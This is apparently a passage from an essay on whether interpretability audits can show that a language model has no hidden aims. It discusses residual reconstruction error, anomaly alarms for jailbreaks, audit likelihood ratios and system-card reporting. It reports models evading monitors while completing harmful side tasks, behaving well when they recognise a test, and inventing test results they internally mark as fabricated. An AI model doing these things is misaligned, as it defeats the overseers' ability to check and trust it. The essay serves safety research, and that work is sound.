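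Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used a less demanding standard, under which an explanation should preserve at least enough of a model's performance to beat the previous, weaker model. He roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 performs no better than GPT-3.5 if it recovers less than 98% of the loss, measured against a baseline that predicts from the frequencies of single words or word pairs. An explanation below that threshold might cover only abilities that had never raised a safety concern, or it might cover some of what was new in GPT-4, but one could not tell which from the average loss.

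Nanda called this a compelling point but raised two objections. He thought much of the safety-relevant difference between the models came from a few crucial places, not from GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. He also suspected some of the lost performance came from disturbing the model during the test. The first objection does not answer Greenblatt's point about the average. The second has some support, because Chen and colleagues later found that adapting a model to its SAE removes part of the rise in loss.

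Participants in the debate also considered applying the bar to tasks on which the newer model is much better. If GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, an explanation that solves 40% must include something GPT-3.5 lacks. This partly answers Nanda's first objection, because it tests the explanation where the models differ most. But the sceptics expected that reaching 40% on such problems would be about as hard as reaching 98% on web text, because solving them uses so many parts of the model.

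The previous-model bar is a sensible minimum for claiming to understand a model's new abilities, but it is far too low for an absence verdict. If the baseline's loss is 5 nats higher than the model's, recovering 98% leaves a gap of 0.1 nats. Reducing the gap to 0.00001 nats would require recovering 99.9998%. The bar also becomes stricter when a developer releases smaller upgrades more often, even though the risk may not have changed.

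By 2025, Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had given up on making the residual small enough for a guarantee. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that researchers would never be able to explain so much of a model that they could be very confident too little was left "to contain the deception". He didn't expect any other method to guarantee that a model wasn't deceptive either, and compared this to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He favours combining several imperfect methods.

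Even a weak audit of a network's internals can catch hidden aims that behavioural tests miss. Suppose the tests miss 30% of hidden aims and the audit misses 80%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 24%, so adding the audit reduces the number missed by a fifth.

The main objection is that current audits may add less than this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that mechanistic tools such as activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words) have not clearly made AI agents better at investigating other models. Internal audits may also miss the same problems that behavioral tests miss, because a model that recognizes a test and behaves well may not activate the mechanisms the audit is meant to detect.

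But methods that rely on a model's text also miss some harmful behavior. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 completed a harmful side task unnoticed in 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when the monitor could not. A second source of evidence is therefore worth having, even if it falls well short of a guarantee.

### Error on individual inputs

Recording the error on every input would avoid some of the weaknesses of averages, because an auditor could report the worst cases and the error on the tokens a verdict relies on, as well as the mean. If a behaviour occurs on one token in a million, a sample of 3 million tokens would probably include at least one instance, while detecting its effect on the mean error would take 10 billion tokens.

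Unusually large errors could also serve as an alarm. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the size of the error with how surprising the active features are:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, s is the median squared error on the training data, z<sub>i</sub> is the strength of feature i, and p<sub>i</sub> is how often that feature is active in training. A feature active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one active on one token in 1,000 adds about 6.9 per unit of strength. A high score therefore means the SAE reconstructs the input badly, uses rare features to represent it, or both.

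The clearest test used a small language model trained on children's stories without typos. When every word in the input contained a typo, nearly 30% more features became active. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words in exam questions reduced accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and also activated more features. Suresh and colleagues also report that SAEs score successful jailbreaks as unusual. The score is available before the model starts to answer, so a developer could use it to select requests for closer inspection.

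The alarm detects unfamiliar inputs, whether or not they are harmful, so most alerts could be false. Suppose the threshold flags 1% of harmless requests and 80% of attacks, and one request in 100,000 is an attack. Only about one flagged request in 1,250 would then be an attack.

High reconstruction error is a better sign of an unsafe input when the autoencoder is trained only on safe ones. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains an autoencoder this way on signals from a model's layers, and treats low error as a sign of a safe input and high error as a sign of a possible attack. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) also trains SAEs only on safe data, with about 206,000 activations per model. But such an autoencoder is less useful for explaining the model. A dictionary also trained on attacks would explain them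 better but flag fewer of them.

An auditor can also abstain from a verdict wherever the error is high. Abstaining would have been right for the scrambled request for a password-searching macro, where almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. But the rule has to apply to whole responses instead of single tokens, because if an auditor abstained on a random 1% of tokens, more than 99% of 500-token responses would contain at least one of them. The cases an auditor abstains on also need another check, such as human review, because an attacker could otherwise use strange wording to avoid scrutiny.

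Neither alarms nor abstention would catch a small signal hidden in an error of ordinary size. In the earlier example with 4,000 dimensions, the rare trigger had a squared length of 0.004, compared with 0.1 for the error. The trigger would raise the squared error by about 4%, which is much smaller than the differences between ordinary tokens. A probe aligned with the trigger's direction would detect it easily, because the signal is more than 12 standard deviations from zero along that direction.

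A probe trained on the residual needs labelled examples of the behaviour to find that direction, and auditors often lack them. Labels can also be ambiguous. In another comment on the 2023 debate, Sam Marks considered a model that represents both "this is true" and "people believe this". If the two agree on every labelled example, nobody can tell which one a probe has learned. He suggested finding all the features that fit the labels and accepting a statement as true only if they all agree. That safeguard fails if the dictionary has a feature for what people believe but none for what is true. A probe on the error vectors might supply the missing signal, but nobody could tell from the labels alone whether it had learned truth.

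### What a clean audit is worth

One participant in the debate suggested dropping the search for a single threshold and asking how much an audit should change someone's mind. Suppose an audit detects a mechanism with probability d when it is present, and raises a false alarm with probability f when it is absent. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the mechanism is absent by the likelihood ratio

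$$\frac{1-f}{1-d}.$$

If there are no false alarms and the detection rate d is 90%, the likelihood ratio is 10. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden aim before the audit should lower that estimate to about 1.1% if the audit finds nothing. One of the sceptics doubted that interpretability would ever provide stronger evidence against scheming than this, even if the field went well.

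At current detection rates, a run that finds nothing justifies a much smaller change in belief. Anthropic's auditing agent found a planted objective in 13% of its runs, so a run that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of only 1.15 and lowers a 10% chance that an objective is present to 8.8%. The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded in 58% of runs, which gives a ratio of 2.4 and lowers the same 10% chance to 4.5%. That tool relied on the model's text, not its internals.

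The size of the residual matters here only through its effect on d. If a mechanism has probability q of being entirely in the residual, an audit of the features alone can detect it with probability at most 1 − q, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/q. A tenfold change therefore requires q to be at most 10%. Researchers don't know q for any real kind of hidden aim, and they cannot infer it from the unexplained variance.

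Planted behaviours are the obvious way to estimate d, but the debate's sceptics argued that the measured rate could be wrong for real models. If the people planting the behaviour can use only simple methods, such as training on examples, it may be easier to detect than a natural hidden aim. If they can use any method, they may optimize the model against the auditors' tools and make the behaviour harder to detect than a natural one.

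Even without this problem, establishing a high detection rate takes many tests. An auditing method would have to succeed on 29 independent planted models in a row to show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of them, and on 299 in a row to show that it detects at least 99%. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 different behaviours, so its tests are not fully independent.

Planted models are more useful for comparing tools, because researchers can test every tool on the same models. In the hidden-objective game, for example, a team with SAEs won, and its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work.

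### What system cards report

Anthropic first included interpretability audits in a system card in September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *AI safety at the frontier* (2025). Readers of two 2026 cards would have trouble judging how much those audits could have missed.

The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the SAE was trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, and how Anthropic chose features to monitor. It gives no reconstruction error there or in its accounts of training monitoring, reckless actions and cover-ups. The card does say that Anthropic flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. This threshold determines how many transcripts need review, but doesn't limit how much the features can miss.

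The omission matters less for that card's main findings, since most of them are claims that some representation is present. The card warns that its verbal descriptions of activations can include invented details, and treats them as solid evidence only when they mention the same concept consistently. That rule is reasonable for deciding that a concept is present, but it doesn't help establish that one is absent.

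The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 comes closer to a verdict that a problem is absent. An AI investigator used a natural language autoencoder to look for differences between the model's internal representations and what it wrote. The findings fell into ten patterns. In one, the model invented a test result and internally represented it as fabricated. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated "significant misalignment concerns".

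This judgement applies only to the patterns the investigator found, mostly in transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. The audit was therefore unlikely to find an aim that had left no trace in the model's behaviour, and it would miss some of the same aims that the monitoring missed. All the activations also came from an early snapshot of the model.

The card's description of the analysis gives neither a reconstruction error nor an upper bound on it. The error should be available, because Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. But Anthropic did not rely on this analysis alone. It acknowledged that a sufficiently clever model might fool its assessments, and it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. The two cards come from one developer, so they are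 not evidence of what others report.

Some papers already publish these figures. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which studies how safety behaviour depends on language, reports L0, explained variance and loss recovered for its SAEs. It measures them on 500 documents unlike the training data and on 200 held-out samples from the training mixture. Only 1% of that mixture shows emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly. A sample of 200 would include about two such examples, so the SAEs could reconstruct both badly and still score well on average.
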